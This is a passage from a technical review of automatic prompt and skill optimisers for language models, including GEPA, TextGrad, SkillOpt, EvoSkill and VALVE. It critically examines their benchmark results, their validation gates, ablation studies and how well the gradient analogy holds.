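| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| PUPA (delegating work without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
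| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 |

Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA beats GRPO by an average of 6 percentage points. Nearly all of that lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, the two benchmarks that involve looking up documents. On the other four, GEPA leads by less than 1 point on average, and on one of them, AIME, it loses by 6. GRPO improved surprisingly little on HotpotQA, gaining 1 point from 24,000 rollouts. For GRPO, they trained only a small add-on to the weights, a common way to save money, but they report a similar result when they trained all of the weights.

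A long prompt can add a lot when the seed is nearly empty, as it was for the second search in HotpotQA. That seed was a single sentence asking the model to produce a query from the question and a summary. GEPA's version for GPT-4.1 mini runs to about a page. It tells the model that the first search has usually found only one of the documents needed, so the query should target the missing one instead of rephrasing the original question. A person who knew the system could have written this in an afternoon, but GEPA derived it from failures, and the score rose from 38 to 69.

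GEPA's other headline claim is that it needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. That ratio comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its final prompt after 678 rollouts. The whole run used 3,593, and there was no way to know at rollout 678 that a better prompt wouldn't follow. Counting full runs, GEPA averaged 3,936 rollouts per benchmark, about a sixth of GRPO's total. Most of these were for validation. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) tries to reduce that number by letting prompts that pass a small screening test be used as parents for new prompts immediately, and postponing full validation until the pool is complete.

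GEPA beat MIPROv2 on all six benchmarks with both models. The abstract cites a 12-point lead on AIME, but 7 of those points come from MIPROv2 lowering the model's score below its unoptimised baseline. The average scores with GPT-4.1 mini are probably a fairer guide: 53.0 with no optimisation, 58.7 for MIPROv2, 59.1 for TextGrad and 65.2 for GEPA. GEPA's prompts were also as little as a ninth as long as MIPROv2's, because MIPROv2's include worked examples.

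### What a gradient guarantees

Suppose the loss L depends smoothly on the weights θ, and let g be its gradient. For a small step size α,

L(θ − αg) ≈ L(θ) − α‖g‖²,

where ‖g‖² is the squared length of the gradient and cannot be negative. So unless g is zero, a small enough step against the gradient must lower the loss on the data that produced it. The chain rule, which lets backpropagation pass through many layers, is also exact. These facts don't promise good results on new data, but they do ensure that each small step goes downhill.

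Written criticism comes with no such assurance. No edit is reliably small, because one added sentence can change everything a model does. Pryzant and colleagues let the model decide how large each edit should be. Criticisms from several tasks also cannot be added together like numbers. TextGrad concatenates them, and the updating model has to resolve any contradictions. The criticism can also be wrong, as the jailbreak example shows.

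Criticism does not reliably stop when there is nothing left to fix. In one example in the appendix to *TextGrad*, the target model correctly counts eight animals, but the feedback is that a shorter answer would speed up the function that compares it with the right one. The next request asks the feedback model to improve the system prompt on that basis. A perfect score would give a numerical gradient of zero. TextGrad's instructions tell the feedback model to stay silent when a variable already works well, but they cannot guarantee that it will.

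### Experiments that spoiled the criticism

The gradient analogy could still describe well how these optimisers behave in practice. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* by breaking parts of the process. If criticism works like a gradient, criticism based on wrong answers should push the prompt in the wrong direction.

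The experiments used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GPQA, on Web of Lies (puzzles about who is telling the truth) and on arithmetic problems with made-up operators. Each run had ten rounds with three training questions per round. In the normal condition, the model saw the correct answers when it wrote its criticism. In other conditions, it saw wrong answers or none, or it rewrote the prompt in one step without separate criticism. In 30 runs per condition, every new prompt was accepted. In another 5 runs per condition, validation scores were used to choose among three new prompts.

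Training on wrong answers did no detectable harm on any of the three datasets. Withholding the answers hurt only on Web of Lies, and only in the runs without validation. Rewriting the prompt in one go was also worse only there. Unlike a neural network, the prompts did not overfit when trained for 100 rounds on the same 30 questions, and training them on consistently wrong answers did not make the model reproduce those answers.

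These tests could miss real effects. With 30 runs per condition, each comparison had about a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, and less chance of detecting a modest one. With 5 runs the chance of detecting a large effect was 12%, so the runs with validation provide almost no evidence about wrong answers. The tasks were all questions with short answers, and Melcer and colleagues note that coding and tool use might behave differently. Still, deliberately false feedback should have a large effect if the analogy holds.

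Their explanation is that the optimiser mostly learns general advice, such as how to format the answer or to reason before answering, and seldom anything specific to a question. A model can give that advice even when the labels it sees are wrong. Their best prompt for Web of Lies even succeeded because of a false claim. A few of those puzzles have no determinable answer, but the model chose "unknown" far too often. A model acting as critic wrongly claimed that one puzzle had a definite answer. The feedback turned this into a rule that every puzzle has one, and the resulting prompt almost banned "unknown", which raised the score.

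But seeing the tasks did help. Merely rewording the prompt brought no detectable gain, although APE-style paraphrasing had helped the older model in ProTeGi's experiments. Asking the model to improve the prompt without any examples helped on GPQA and arithmetic, and criticism based on examples did better still on arithmetic and Web of Lies. Guo and colleagues found that models damaged expert skills when they rewrote them blind, which is compatible with these results because Melcer and colleagues started from a sentence like "Answer the given multiple choice question", which contains no expert knowledge to lose.

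Agents are the closer comparison for skills. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) analysed the logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents edit their own code. The system picked at random which failure to show the editing agent, so the paper could test whether an edit fixed that failure more often than the other failures of the agent being edited. Over 145 edits, the agent fixed the failure it had been shown 8.3% of the time and the others 11.6% of the time, a gap that chance could explain. This doesn't show that the feedback was useless, because the agent's task was to make general improvements, and an edit that removed a cause shared by many failures would look undirected in this test.

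A controlled experiment by He provides a cleaner check. Small open models revised their instructions after seeing either the failure in question or a different failure from the same category. Seeing the relevant failure made a fix 20 points more likely with Qwen3-4B and 7 points more likely with Phi-4-mini, though the latter difference was not statistically significant. Specific criticism can therefore steer an edit, but fixing the target failure did not reliably raise accuracy on held-out questions. Accuracy rose mainly where many failures shared one repairable cause, such as an error that He had planted in the instructions or a misunderstanding about how a tool worked. When the starting instructions were sound, targeted fixes lowered the score, mostly because the model rewrote the line that controlled the length and format of its answers. GEPA, which He also tested, reached about the same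 average accuracy as a plain loop of eight revisions.

If the criticism often does so little, much of the improvement must come from choosing among the resulting prompts. Melcer and colleagues tested this on Web of Lies, the task where validation had helped most. Writing one new prompt per round and keeping it only if it scored higher was not detectably better than accepting every new prompt. Writing five per round and keeping the best was clearly better. On this task, validation seems to have helped by giving the optimiser more chances to find a good prompt, and any benefit from blocking bad ones was too small to detect.

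He reached a similar result by simulating the Darwin Gödel Machine with edits that were as likely to hurt as to help, so that only the selection rules favoured the better agents. The best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, still rose from 0.20 to a median of 0.51, compared with 0.50 for the real system. When the real system kept every working edit regardless of its score, the best result in 80 attempts was 0.233.

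## How does an optimiser that accepts only score-raising edits work?

If prompt optimisers owe much of their gain to choosing among versions, the rule for choosing matters a great deal. Yang and colleagues, from Microsoft and three Chinese universities, released SkillOpt in May 2026. It applies a strict selection rule at every step.

SkillOpt works on one skill file for one target model, and its default optimiser model is GPT-5.5. Between steps, it keeps the current skill and its validation score, the scores of all versions tested so far, a list of failed edits, and notes that the optimiser model wrote for its later calls.

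### One step, with the default settings

SkillOpt starts by running the seed skill on all the validation tasks, which gives it a score to beat. It then goes through the training set four times. Each pass is an epoch, in which SkillOpt shuffles the training tasks and divides them into batches of 40. Each batch makes one step:

1. **Collect rollouts.** The target model attempts the 40 tasks with the current skill. The harness stores the messages, tool calls, command outputs, answers and scores.
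2. **Group.** SkillOpt separates the failures from the successes and divides each pile into groups of up to 8 rollouts.
3. **Reflect.** The optimiser model reads one group at a time. From a group of failures it picks out causes that several rollouts share and proposes edits to fix them. From a group of successes it proposes rules that would preserve good habits the skill does not mention yet. Its instructions forbid edits that contain values from particular tasks.
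4. **Merge.** The optimiser model combines the proposals from the failure groups, then those from the success groups, then the two lists. It removes duplicates, settles contradictions and estimates how many groups support each edit. Fixes for failures take priority.
5. **Rank and cut.** The optimiser model ranks the merged edits, putting those that address the most common failures at the top. SkillOpt keeps only as many as the edit budget allows, which is 4 at the start of a run and 2 at the end.
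6. **Apply.** Ordinary code makes the edits, which produces a candidate skill.
7. **Gate.** The target model attempts every validation task with the candidate. If the score is higher than the current skill's, the candidate takes its place. If the score is lower or the same, SkillOpt discards the candidate and records the failed edits.

An edit can append text to the end of the file, insert text after a passage, replace a passage or delete one. The optimiser model has to quote the passage exactly so that the code can find it. Everything it does not quote stays the same, which avoids the context collapse that Zhang and colleagues saw when a model had to reproduce a whole file. SkillOpt also has a non-default mode in which the model rewrites the full skill from a few suggestions.

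The edit budget follows a cosine curve. In the usual form of such a schedule, step t of a run with T steps has the budget

L(t) = 2 + (4 − 2) × (1 + cos(πt/T)) / 2,

rounded to a whole number. The budget stays near 4 for a while, reaches 3 halfway through and ends at 2. The idea is to make larger changes early and smaller corrections later.

In the notation used earlier, with s for the current skill and s′ for the candidate, the gate is

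replace s by s′ if Ĵ(s′) > Ĵ(s),

where Ĵ is the mean score over the validation tasks. SkillOpt stores each score under a hash, a short code that it computes from the skill's text. If the optimiser model proposes a version that has already failed, the program looks up the old score and saves the rollouts. It doesn't measure the current skill again either, so a lucky score stays in place as the one to beat.

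Microsoft's *SkillOpt Documentation & Reproduction Guide* lists three outcomes for the gate, including one for a candidate that beats the current skill but not the best skill so far. This cannot happen under the paper's rules. The current skill and the best skill both start as the seed, and a candidate replaces the current skill only if it scores higher. The two are therefore always the same file, and a reimplementation of the paper's version needs to keep only one.

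### Two steps on the bakery's workbooks

Suppose the bakery now has 120 training workbooks and 30 validation workbooks, and the target model passes 17 of the 30 with the seed skill.

In step 1, the target model attempts 40 training workbooks and fails 16. The failures form two groups of 8, and the 24 successes form three groups. For both failure groups, the optimiser model proposes rules to write numbers instead of formulas and to search for the header row. It also proposes a rule to ignore capitals and stray spaces in product names for one of these groups, and a rule to put totals in column F for the other. For two of the success groups, it proposes a rule to reopen the saved file and check it, and for the third, a rule to keep the original formatting.

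That makes nine proposals. Merging combines the duplicates and drops the rule about column F, which suits only some workbooks, leaving five edits. The budget is 4, so the lowest-ranked one, the rule about formatting, is left out. With the other four added, the target model passes 19 of the 30 validation workbooks. That is more than 17, so the candidate becomes the current skill.

In step 2, the target model fails 12 of the next 40 training workbooks. After merging and ranking, SkillOpt makes two edits. One replaces the rule about the header row with a more precise version, and the other appends a rule that a blank quantity means zero. The second rule fixes the result on a validation workbook in which cafés leave a cell empty when they order nothing. But it breaks another in which a blank means the order has not come in yet, so the total should stay blank too. The candidate passes 19 of 30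 validation workbooks, which only ties the current score, so SkillOpt rejects it.

SkillOpt rejects both edits, even though the one about the header row may have been sound, because the gate tests all the edits of a step together. It stores the two edits, the unchanged score and the failures from that batch, and includes this record in the optimiser model's prompt in step 3. The model might then propose a narrower rule, such as treating a blank as zero only if the order date on that row is filled in. SkillOpt clears the record at the end of the epoch.

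### What the gate guarantees

A gate of this kind can never lower the validation score. It also limits how often the skill can change. Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization*, prove that if every accepted change must raise the validation score by at least ρ, and the gate carries scores forward without measuring them again, the number K of accepted changes satisfies

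K ≤ (1 − Ĵ₀) / ρ,

where Ĵ₀ is the seed skill's score. The proof is short: the score starts at Ĵ₀, cannot exceed 1 and climbs by at least ρ each time. With 30 pass-or-fail workbooks, the smallest possible rise is 1/30. The bakery's seed passes 17, so SkillOpt can accept at most 13 updates however long it runs.

This guarantee covers only the 30 validation workbooks. A skill's score can rise on them without rising on new ones, partly because scores vary from run to run. In simulations reported in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026), a gate that runs each validation task once accepted 24 to 41% of candidates that were no different from the current skill.

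The total also doesn't show which tasks an edit fixes and which it breaks, as *SAGE* (2026) points out. The bakery's rise from 17 to 19 could mean that the edit repaired two workbooks and broke none, or that it repaired six and broke four. SkillOpt treats the two cases alike, although the second would worry the bakery more.

Yang and colleagues reject ties so that the skill cannot drift through changes that bring no measured gain. This means SkillOpt also rejects harmless tidying, such as merging two overlapping rules without changing the score. The file therefore tends to grow, and the optimiser model rarely proposes shortening it anyway. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* reports that only one of 59 edits by three editors built on a DeepSeek model made the skill shorter.

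Ties are most common when the validation set is small. With ten tasks or fewer, Yang and colleagues warn in the notes to their code, a pass-or-fail gate often rejects every candidate. They offer two alternatives for graders that can give partial credit. The gate can compare the partial scores, or a mixture:

mixed score = (1 − w) × pass-or-fail score + w × partial score,

with w = 0.5 unless the user changes it. All the results in the paper come from the pass-or-fail gate.

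An optimiser can also decide which edits to accept without a grader. In *Self-Supervised Skill Optimization* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a judge model compares the old skill's and the new skill's work on each validation task without knowing the right answer. The new skill is accepted only if it wins more comparisons than it loses. This makes the method usable for work that no program can mark, but the choice of edits then depends on the judge's preferences.

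### The slow update at the end of an epoch

From the second epoch on, SkillOpt ends each epoch with what Yang and colleagues call a slow update. The target model attempts the same 20 training tasks twice, once with the skill from the end of the previous epoch and once with the current one. SkillOpt sorts the tasks into those that improved, got worse, failed both times or passed both times. The optimiser model reads this comparison and writes a block of advice for the target model, giving top priority to preventing new failures. The block goes into a part of the skill file that the ordinary steps cannot edit, and the next slow update overwrites it.

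The optimiser model also writes a memo, which Yang and colleagues call the meta skill, about the kinds of edits that have helped or hurt. Later calls to the optimiser model include the memo, but the target model never receives it and it is not part of the finished skill.

In the paper's experiments, the advice had to pass the gate like any other edit. The released code now skips this test by default, so one edit per epoch enters the skill regardless of its effect on the score. Setting the option slow_update_gate_with_selection to true restores the test.

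The comparison is probably less informative than it sounds. In some of the runs described below, SkillOpt accepted only one update in the whole run, so the skills at the ends of two successive epochs must usually have been identical. When they were, any task that "improved" or "got worse" did so by chance.

### How far the likeness to neural network training goes

Yang and colleagues designed SkillOpt as a copy of neural network training, and Microsoft's guide matches most of its parts to a counterpart there.

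| Part of SkillOpt | Counterpart in network training | Where the likeness stops |
|---|---|---|
| Batch of 40 rollouts | Batch of training examples | The optimiser model reads at most 8 rollouts at once |
| Merging proposals | Averaging gradients | A model decides which proposals agree and which to drop |
| Edit budget, 4 falling to 2 | Learning rate and its schedule | The budget limits the number of edits and not their size |
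| Gate | Validation set and early stopping | SkillOpt tests every step and can undo it |
| Slow update | Momentum | Momentum adds past steps to the next one by a formula, while the slow update adds a paragraph of advice |
| Optimiser model's memo | Meta-learning | The memo is only more text in a prompt |
| Record of rejected edits | None listed | Network training keeps no list of steps that failed |

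The comparison between the edit budget and a learning rate is the weakest. Halving a network's learning rate halves the distance its weights move, but halving the edit budget has no such predictable effect, because one edit can be a word or a page. On OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury bulletins, a single accepted update lengthened the skill from 145 to 883 tokens.

SkillOpt has no reliable gradient to follow, so it proposes an edit, measures the score on the validation tasks and keeps the edit only if the score rises. This is a form of hill climbing. Ordinary training follows the gradient on the training data, and engineers check the validation score only occasionally to decide when to stop. Because SkillOpt uses that score to accept or reject every edit, the validation tasks effectively become a second training set.

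### What happened when the researchers removed parts

Yang and colleagues removed parts of SkillOpt one at a time and optimised new skills with GPT-5.5 as both the target model and the optimiser model. They used SpreadsheetBench, LiveMath and SearchQA, in which the model answers questions from supplied passages. The test scores, in percent, were:

| Version of SkillOpt | SearchQA | SpreadsheetBench | LiveMath |
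|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, default settings | 87.1 | 77.5 | 61.3 |
| No edit budget | 84.6 | 75.7 | 57.3 |
| No record of rejected edits | 85.5 | 72.9 | 58.9 |
| No memo for the optimiser model | 85.1 | 75.7 | 58.1 |
| No memo and no slow update | 86.3 | 55.0 | 59.7 |

Every removal lowered the score on all three benchmarks, but the case for the slow update rests on SpreadsheetBench alone. Removing both the memo and the slow update lowered the score there by 22.5 points, the largest drop. The slow update seems to be responsible for most of that drop, because removing the memo alone lowered the score by only 1.8 points. On the other two benchmarks, the version with neither did slightly better than the version that kept the slow update but not the memo.

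Most of the other differences are small, and Yang and colleagues report one score for each setting, with no repeat runs. The default settings appear again in a separate comparison of edit budgets, where SkillOpt scored 86.5, 78.2 and 56.5. On LiveMath, two runs of what should be the same configuration differ by 4.8 points, which is more than the loss from removing any of the parts.

The comparison of budgets also doesn't show that 4 is an especially good value. Budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 gave SearchQA scores between 85.5 and 87.0, with no clear trend. On SpreadsheetBench, 4 and 16 tied for the best score and 8 had the worst. On LiveMath, 8 was best and 4 was worst. In the paper, a constant budget did a little better than the cosine schedule on all three benchmarks, although Microsoft's guide says the cosine schedule tends to do better.

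Group size also matters little. When the optimiser model read one rollout at a time, the scores were 85.9, 75.4 and 60.5, each within about 2 points of the default. This may be because merging favours edits that several groups support, which can filter out one-off mistakes even when each reflection covers a single rollout.

On SpreadsheetBench, the score rose from 47.5 with one training example to 69.0 with a fifth of the training set and 78.0 with all of it. Scores on SearchQA stopped improving well before the full training set was used. A better optimiser model also helps. The small models GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano gained 56 to 74% as much from writing the edits to their own skills as from edits by GPT-5.5.

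SkillOpt's main scores for GPT-5.5 on the three benchmarks are 87.3, 80.7 and 66.9. Each equals the best score from the comparisons of budgets and schedules, and none came from the default settings. The best setting was a constant budget for SearchQA and SpreadsheetBench, and a budget of 8 for LiveMath. Yang and colleagues appear to have used the best settings for each benchmark in the main results. If they chose them by looking at these test scores, the main results are somewhat too high.

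### The missing run without a gate

The gate matters most to the argument, but the paper reports no run without it, even in the appendix. Yang and colleagues still say their ablations show that the method is sensitive to the gate, among other parts. Users cannot easily run the missing test themselves, because the released code stops with an error if they try to turn the gate off.

Yang and colleagues point out that SkillOpt accepts very few updates, and they take this as evidence that the gate is useful. But the low acceptance rate doesn't show that the rejected updates would have hurt performance on new tasks, because a strict gate would reject most updates even if they were harmless.

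The best evidence comes from VALVE, an optimiser that Li and colleagues built at Microsoft and several universities. VALVE fixes bugs in a software project, one task after another, and stores what it learns as separate principles and skills. A search step picks the relevant ones for each new task. When some of its three attempts at a task pass and others fail, a model compares the attempts and proposes up to three principles and three skills. VALVE adds them only if they raise the score on 50 validation tasks by at least 2 points.

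Li and colleagues ran VALVE with and without this gate on four projects of about 1,000 tasks each, using three models (GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and MiniMax-M2.7). They then tested both versions on 100 other tasks per project. On average, the models solved 63.9% of the test tasks without stored skills, 64.9% with VALVE but no gate, and 78.9% with the gate. The gated version did better in all 12 combinations of model and project.

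When Claude was run on the project pygments without the gate, the pass rate rose to 91.7% and then fell to 80.0% as the collection grew. With the gate, the rate peaked at 97.0% and ended at 92.3%. Across all the runs, the collection built with the gate was one eleventh the size of the one built without it.

A gate probably helps VALVE more than it helps SkillOpt. Without a gate, VALVE keeps adding items for hundreds of tasks, whereas SkillOpt edits one short file over a few dozen steps and can delete a bad rule later. VALVE also runs each validation task three times, so its gate makes fewer mistakes. Melcer and colleagues, who worked with short prompts and single answers, detected no benefit from a gate that judged one new prompt per round. A gate probably helps SkillOpt too, but likely by less than 14 points.

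### How long the skills are and what they cost

SkillOpt's finished skills are short. Yang and colleagues report the following figures for six runs with GPT-5.5 in both roles. DocVQA is a set of questions about images of documents.

| Benchmark | Seed skill, tokens | Final skill, tokens | Accepted updates | Training tokens, millions | Millions of tokens per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
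| SearchQA | 16 | 857 | 4 | 213.8 | 37.9 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 224 | 1,995 | 4 | 21.4 | 0.6 |
| OfficeQA | 145 | 883 | 1 | 20.8 | 1.1 |
| DocVQA | 81 | 959 | 3 | 188.2 | 46.4 |
| LiveMath | 154 | 379 | 1 | 23.2 | 3.6 |
| ALFWorld | 516 | 1,321 | 2 | 59.3 | 15.9 |

The final skills range from 379 to 1,995 tokens, well under the recommended limit of 5,000. A person can read any of them in a few minutes. SkillOpt adds no model calls once the skill is in use, though the model has to read the extra text on each call.

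Yang and colleagues report one to four accepted "edits", but they are counting accepted steps, each of which can contain several edits. That is how the one accepted change to the OfficeQA skill could add more than 700 tokens.

Most of the rollouts are for validation. The SearchQA data has 400 training questions and 200 validation questions, and a run at the default settings has four epochs of 10 steps. Over those 40 steps, the target model answers 1,600 training questions, plus up to 8,000 validation questions to test the 40 candidates. SkillOpt accepted four updates in that run, so most of the 213.8 million tokens went to testing candidates that were no better.

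Optimisation used between 0.6 million tokens per point gained on SpreadsheetBench and 46.4 million on DocVQA. Dividing the total tokens by these figures gives gains of about 4 to 19 points on every benchmark except SpreadsheetBench, but the paper's main results show gains of 10 to 39 points over no skill on the same five. Yang and colleagues may have measured the smaller gains relative to the seed skill, which already contained some instructions. Measured against no skill, OfficeQA would take about 0.5 million tokens per point instead of 1.1 million.

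Optimising a skill uses tokens only once, so it makes sense for a task that an agent does thousands of times a week but very little sense for one that comes up twice.

### EvoSkill: a folder that grows

Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSkill*, had published a different design two months before SkillOpt. EvoSkill does not polish one file. It starts an agent with no skills and builds up a folder of them, some with scripts. (A later system by other researchers has almost the same name, EvoSkills.)

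Three agents share the work. An executor attempts the training tasks. A proposer reads the failed attempts alongside the correct answers and decides whether to create a new skill or edit an existing one. A skill-builder then writes the files. The proposer also sees all earlier proposals and their scores. This history serves the same purpose as SkillOpt's record of rejected edits but lasts for the whole run.

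EvoSkill has no edit budget, and its gate is looser. It keeps up to a fixed number of the best agents found so far, each with its own folder of skills, and takes turns improving them. While the group has free places, any new agent can join, even one that scores lower than its parent. Once the group is full, a new agent must score higher on the validation set than the weakest member. A weak version can therefore stay in the group long enough for a later change to improve it, much as GEPA keeps prompts that are not the best on average.

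Alzubi and colleagues tested EvoSkill with Claude Code and Opus 4.5 on OfficeQA. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 60.6% to 65.8% with 24 training questions and to 64.5% with 36. The best result, about 68%, came from pooling the skills of separate runs, which is easier with a folder than with a single file. On SealQA, a set of questions for which web searches return conflicting results, accuracy rose from 26.6% to 38.7%.

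The validation set for OfficeQA had 17 questions, so one question was worth about 6 points, more than the gain from 24 training questions. Alzubi and colleagues also ran each configuration once because of the cost. The score differences between 24 and 36 training questions, and between one run's skills and the pooled collection, are small enough that a second run could reverse them.

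## Do optimised skills beat hand-written ones and rival optimisers?

Skills optimised by SkillOpt scored best or tied for best in all 52 combinations of model, benchmark and harness tested in the paper that introduced the optimiser. Yang and colleagues ran seven target models, from GPT-5.5 down to the small open model Qwen3.5-4B, on six benchmarks in direct chat. They also ran GPT-5.5 inside Codex and Claude Code, on five benchmarks each. Other researchers have since found much less consistent gains.

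### SkillOpt's own comparison

In direct chat, SkillOpt had five rivals. An expert wrote one skill for each benchmark, and GPT-5.5 wrote another in a single attempt. The other three were the prompt optimisers TextGrad and GEPA, and Trace2Skill, which condenses lessons from rollouts into a skill without a validation gate. With GPT-5.5 as the target model, the main test scores, in percent, were:

| Benchmark | No skill | Human skill | TextGrad | GEPA | SkillOpt |
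|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 77.7 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 84.8 | 87.3 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 41.8 | 72.9 | 41.1 | 73.6 | 80.7 |
| OfficeQA | 33.1 | 66.9 | 42.0 | 63.9 | 72.1 |
| DocVQA | 78.8 | 90.1 | 87.2 | 89.1 | 91.2 |
| LiveMath | 37.6 | 38.4 | 49.2 | 43.2 | 66.9 |
| ALFWorld | 83.6 | 91.8 | 82.8 | 85.8 | 95.5 |
| Average | 58.8 | 73.7 | 64.0 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

On DocVQA, the expert's skill came within 1.1 points of SkillOpt's, which took 188 million tokens to produce. On LiveMath, the expert's skill was almost useless and SkillOpt led it by 28.5 points. Part of this gap probably comes from a SkillOpt rule that tells the model to rank the answer options by how strong a theorem each one states, and to prefer a justified strong result to a weaker one that is also true. An expert who had not studied scored answers to these questions could easily miss this rule. LiveMath accounts for more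 than half of SkillOpt's average lead over the human skills. On the other five benchmarks, the lead averages 4.7 points.

The experts were also at a disadvantage, because SkillOpt could study hundreds of scored attempts, whereas the human skills stayed as first written. Yang and colleagues did not test how well an expert would do with the same attempts to study and a few hours to revise the skill.

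The human-written skills were not tailored to each model. On ALFWorld, the expert's skill raised GPT-5.5's score by 8.2 points but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's from 73.1 to 56.7. SkillOpt writes a new skill for each target model, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 85.8 with the one written for it.

SkillOpt beat EvoSkill by an average of 14.0 points in Codex and 3.2 points in Claude Code. More than a third of the lead in Codex comes from SearchQA, where EvoSkill's skills lowered the score from 81.8 to 61.4. The human-written skill scored 84.1 there, and SkillOpt's scored 87.3.

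### The settings behind the headline scores

Three of the SkillOpt scores in the table equal the best results from the paper's comparisons of settings. The default settings gave 87.1 on SearchQA, 77.5 on SpreadsheetBench and 61.3 on LiveMath. In their summary on Microsoft's website, Yang and colleagues use both SpreadsheetBench figures, with 80.7 as the main result and 77.5 as the baseline for tests that remove parts of the optimiser.

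Yang and colleagues don't explain how they chose the settings for the main results. Choosing them by validation score would be legitimate, but the comparisons in the paper use test scores. However, the researchers don't always seem to have reported their best run. In a case study, a skill that GPT-5.5 optimised for GPT-5.4-nano scored 74.6 on ALFWorld, but the main results give 69.4 for that pairing.

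The figures from SkillOpt's default settings are safer to use. With them, its average falls from 82.3 to 80.8 and its average lead over the best rival on each benchmark shrinks from 5.4 points to 3.9, but it still comes first on all three affected benchmarks. With a linear schedule, however, it scored 72.9 on SpreadsheetBench, just below GEPA's 73.6. Someone who runs SkillOpt with its default settings should expect a score closer to 77.5 than 80.7 on that benchmark.

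The main results also leave out the score of the seed skill, which optimisation starts from. If the paper's cost figures measure gains from the seed, optimisation added about 12 points on average, not 23.5. On LiveMath, the seed alone would have lifted GPT-5.5 from 37.6 to about 60, far above its score with the expert's skill.

SkillOpt's clean sweep is a little surprising, because it leads its best rival by less than one point in about ten of the 42 direct-chat comparisons. Two runs with the same settings differed by 4.8 points on LiveMath, so a method with such narrow leads would normally lose a few comparisons by chance. The description of the baselines also omits the number of rollouts that TextGrad and GEPA used, which may have been similar to SkillOpt's or much smaller.

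### GEPA and SkillOpt on two other models

Researchers at the Italian company Evision and the University of Catania ran the official versions of both optimisers in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*. The target models were DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the edits. The tests were 500 questions from HotpotQA and 250 competition problems from a set called MATH-500. On HotpotQA the score measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one. The table gives the test score with a one-line prompt, in percent, and the change in points with each alternative:

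| Benchmark and model | One-line prompt | GEPA | SkillOpt | Hand-engineered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 81.5 | −0.6 | −6.2 | −2.1 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 82.2 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −2.4 |
| MATH-500, DeepSeek | 85.2 | +5.6 | +0.4 | +2.0 |
| MATH-500, Qwen | 82.8 | +7.6 | +3.6 | +4.0 |

GEPA did better than SkillOpt in all four cases, and SkillOpt never beat the hand-engineered prompt. A shortage of attempts doesn't explain this, because SkillOpt's settings allowed about 2,400 attempts at HotpotQA questions during optimisation, compared with 1,220 for GEPA. But SkillOpt ran for two epochs instead of the usual four and studied 15 training tasks per step instead of 40, so its edits were based on less evidence than in the original paper.

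SkillOpt's run on HotpotQA with Qwen shows that validation gains may not carry over to the test set. The run accepted one of 20 proposed edits, which raised the validation score from 62.0 to 77.6, but the resulting skill lost 3.2 points on the test set. The seed's validation score of 62.0 was about 20 points below the one-line prompt's test score. Whatever its cause, that low starting score left the new skill plenty of room to look better. An earlier run of the whole procedure with Qwen produced a different skill that lost only 0.3 points on the test set, so the size of the loss varies between runs.

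The edit accepted for DeepSeek told the model to include qualifying phrases in its answers, such as "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211". This suited a few validation questions, but on the test set it made answers longer and lowered the score.

In a pilot, both optimisers started from a hand-tuned HotpotQA prompt. GEPA ran for almost ten hours and returned the prompt unchanged. SkillOpt ran for eleven hours and rejected all 20 of its own edits. In the main experiment, the hand-engineered prompt did worse than a one-line prompt on both models. This suggests that no instructions, human or automatic, could help much on this task, rather than that the person who tuned the prompt had already found everything useful.

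This study tested short-answer questions without tools and ran each optimiser once per model and benchmark in the main experiment. SkillOpt's largest reported gains are on multi-step work, such as editing workbooks, which the study did not test.

*Skill Issue* (2026) tested agents with skills for three software projects, kotest, ktor and koog. The agents solved 51 of 69 test tasks with GEPA's skills, compared with 43 with the starting skills. SkillOpt's skills did slightly better than the starting skills on two projects and worse on the third. GEPA's gain may be real, but none of these differences is statistically significant. With only 20 to 26 test tasks per project, a new skill would have to win four out of every five tasks that the agents solved with just one of the two skills to reach significance.

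### Ten rounds of feedback on five benchmarks

Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills*, ran a simpler loop on five of SkillOpt's benchmarks. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4-Pro each edited their own skills. In each round, the model attempted up to 40 training tasks, proposed up to four edits and then attempted every validation task with the new skill. The loop kept the new skill for the next round if the validation score did not fall, and saved it as the best version only if the score rose. It ran for up to ten rounds and kept no record of rejected edits.

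For each model and benchmark, Liu and colleagues ran the loop three times. The model saw both failed and successful attempts in one run, only failures in another and only successes in the third. They then picked the skill with the best validation score. Its change in test score from the seed, in points, was:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | +35.6 | +37.7 | +28.8 |
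| LiveMath | −6.6 | +22.6 | +10.4 |
| SearchQA | +2.3 | −0.4 | +0.9 |
| OfficeQA | +6.8 | seed kept | seed kept |
| DocVQA | seed kept | +0.5 | not tested |

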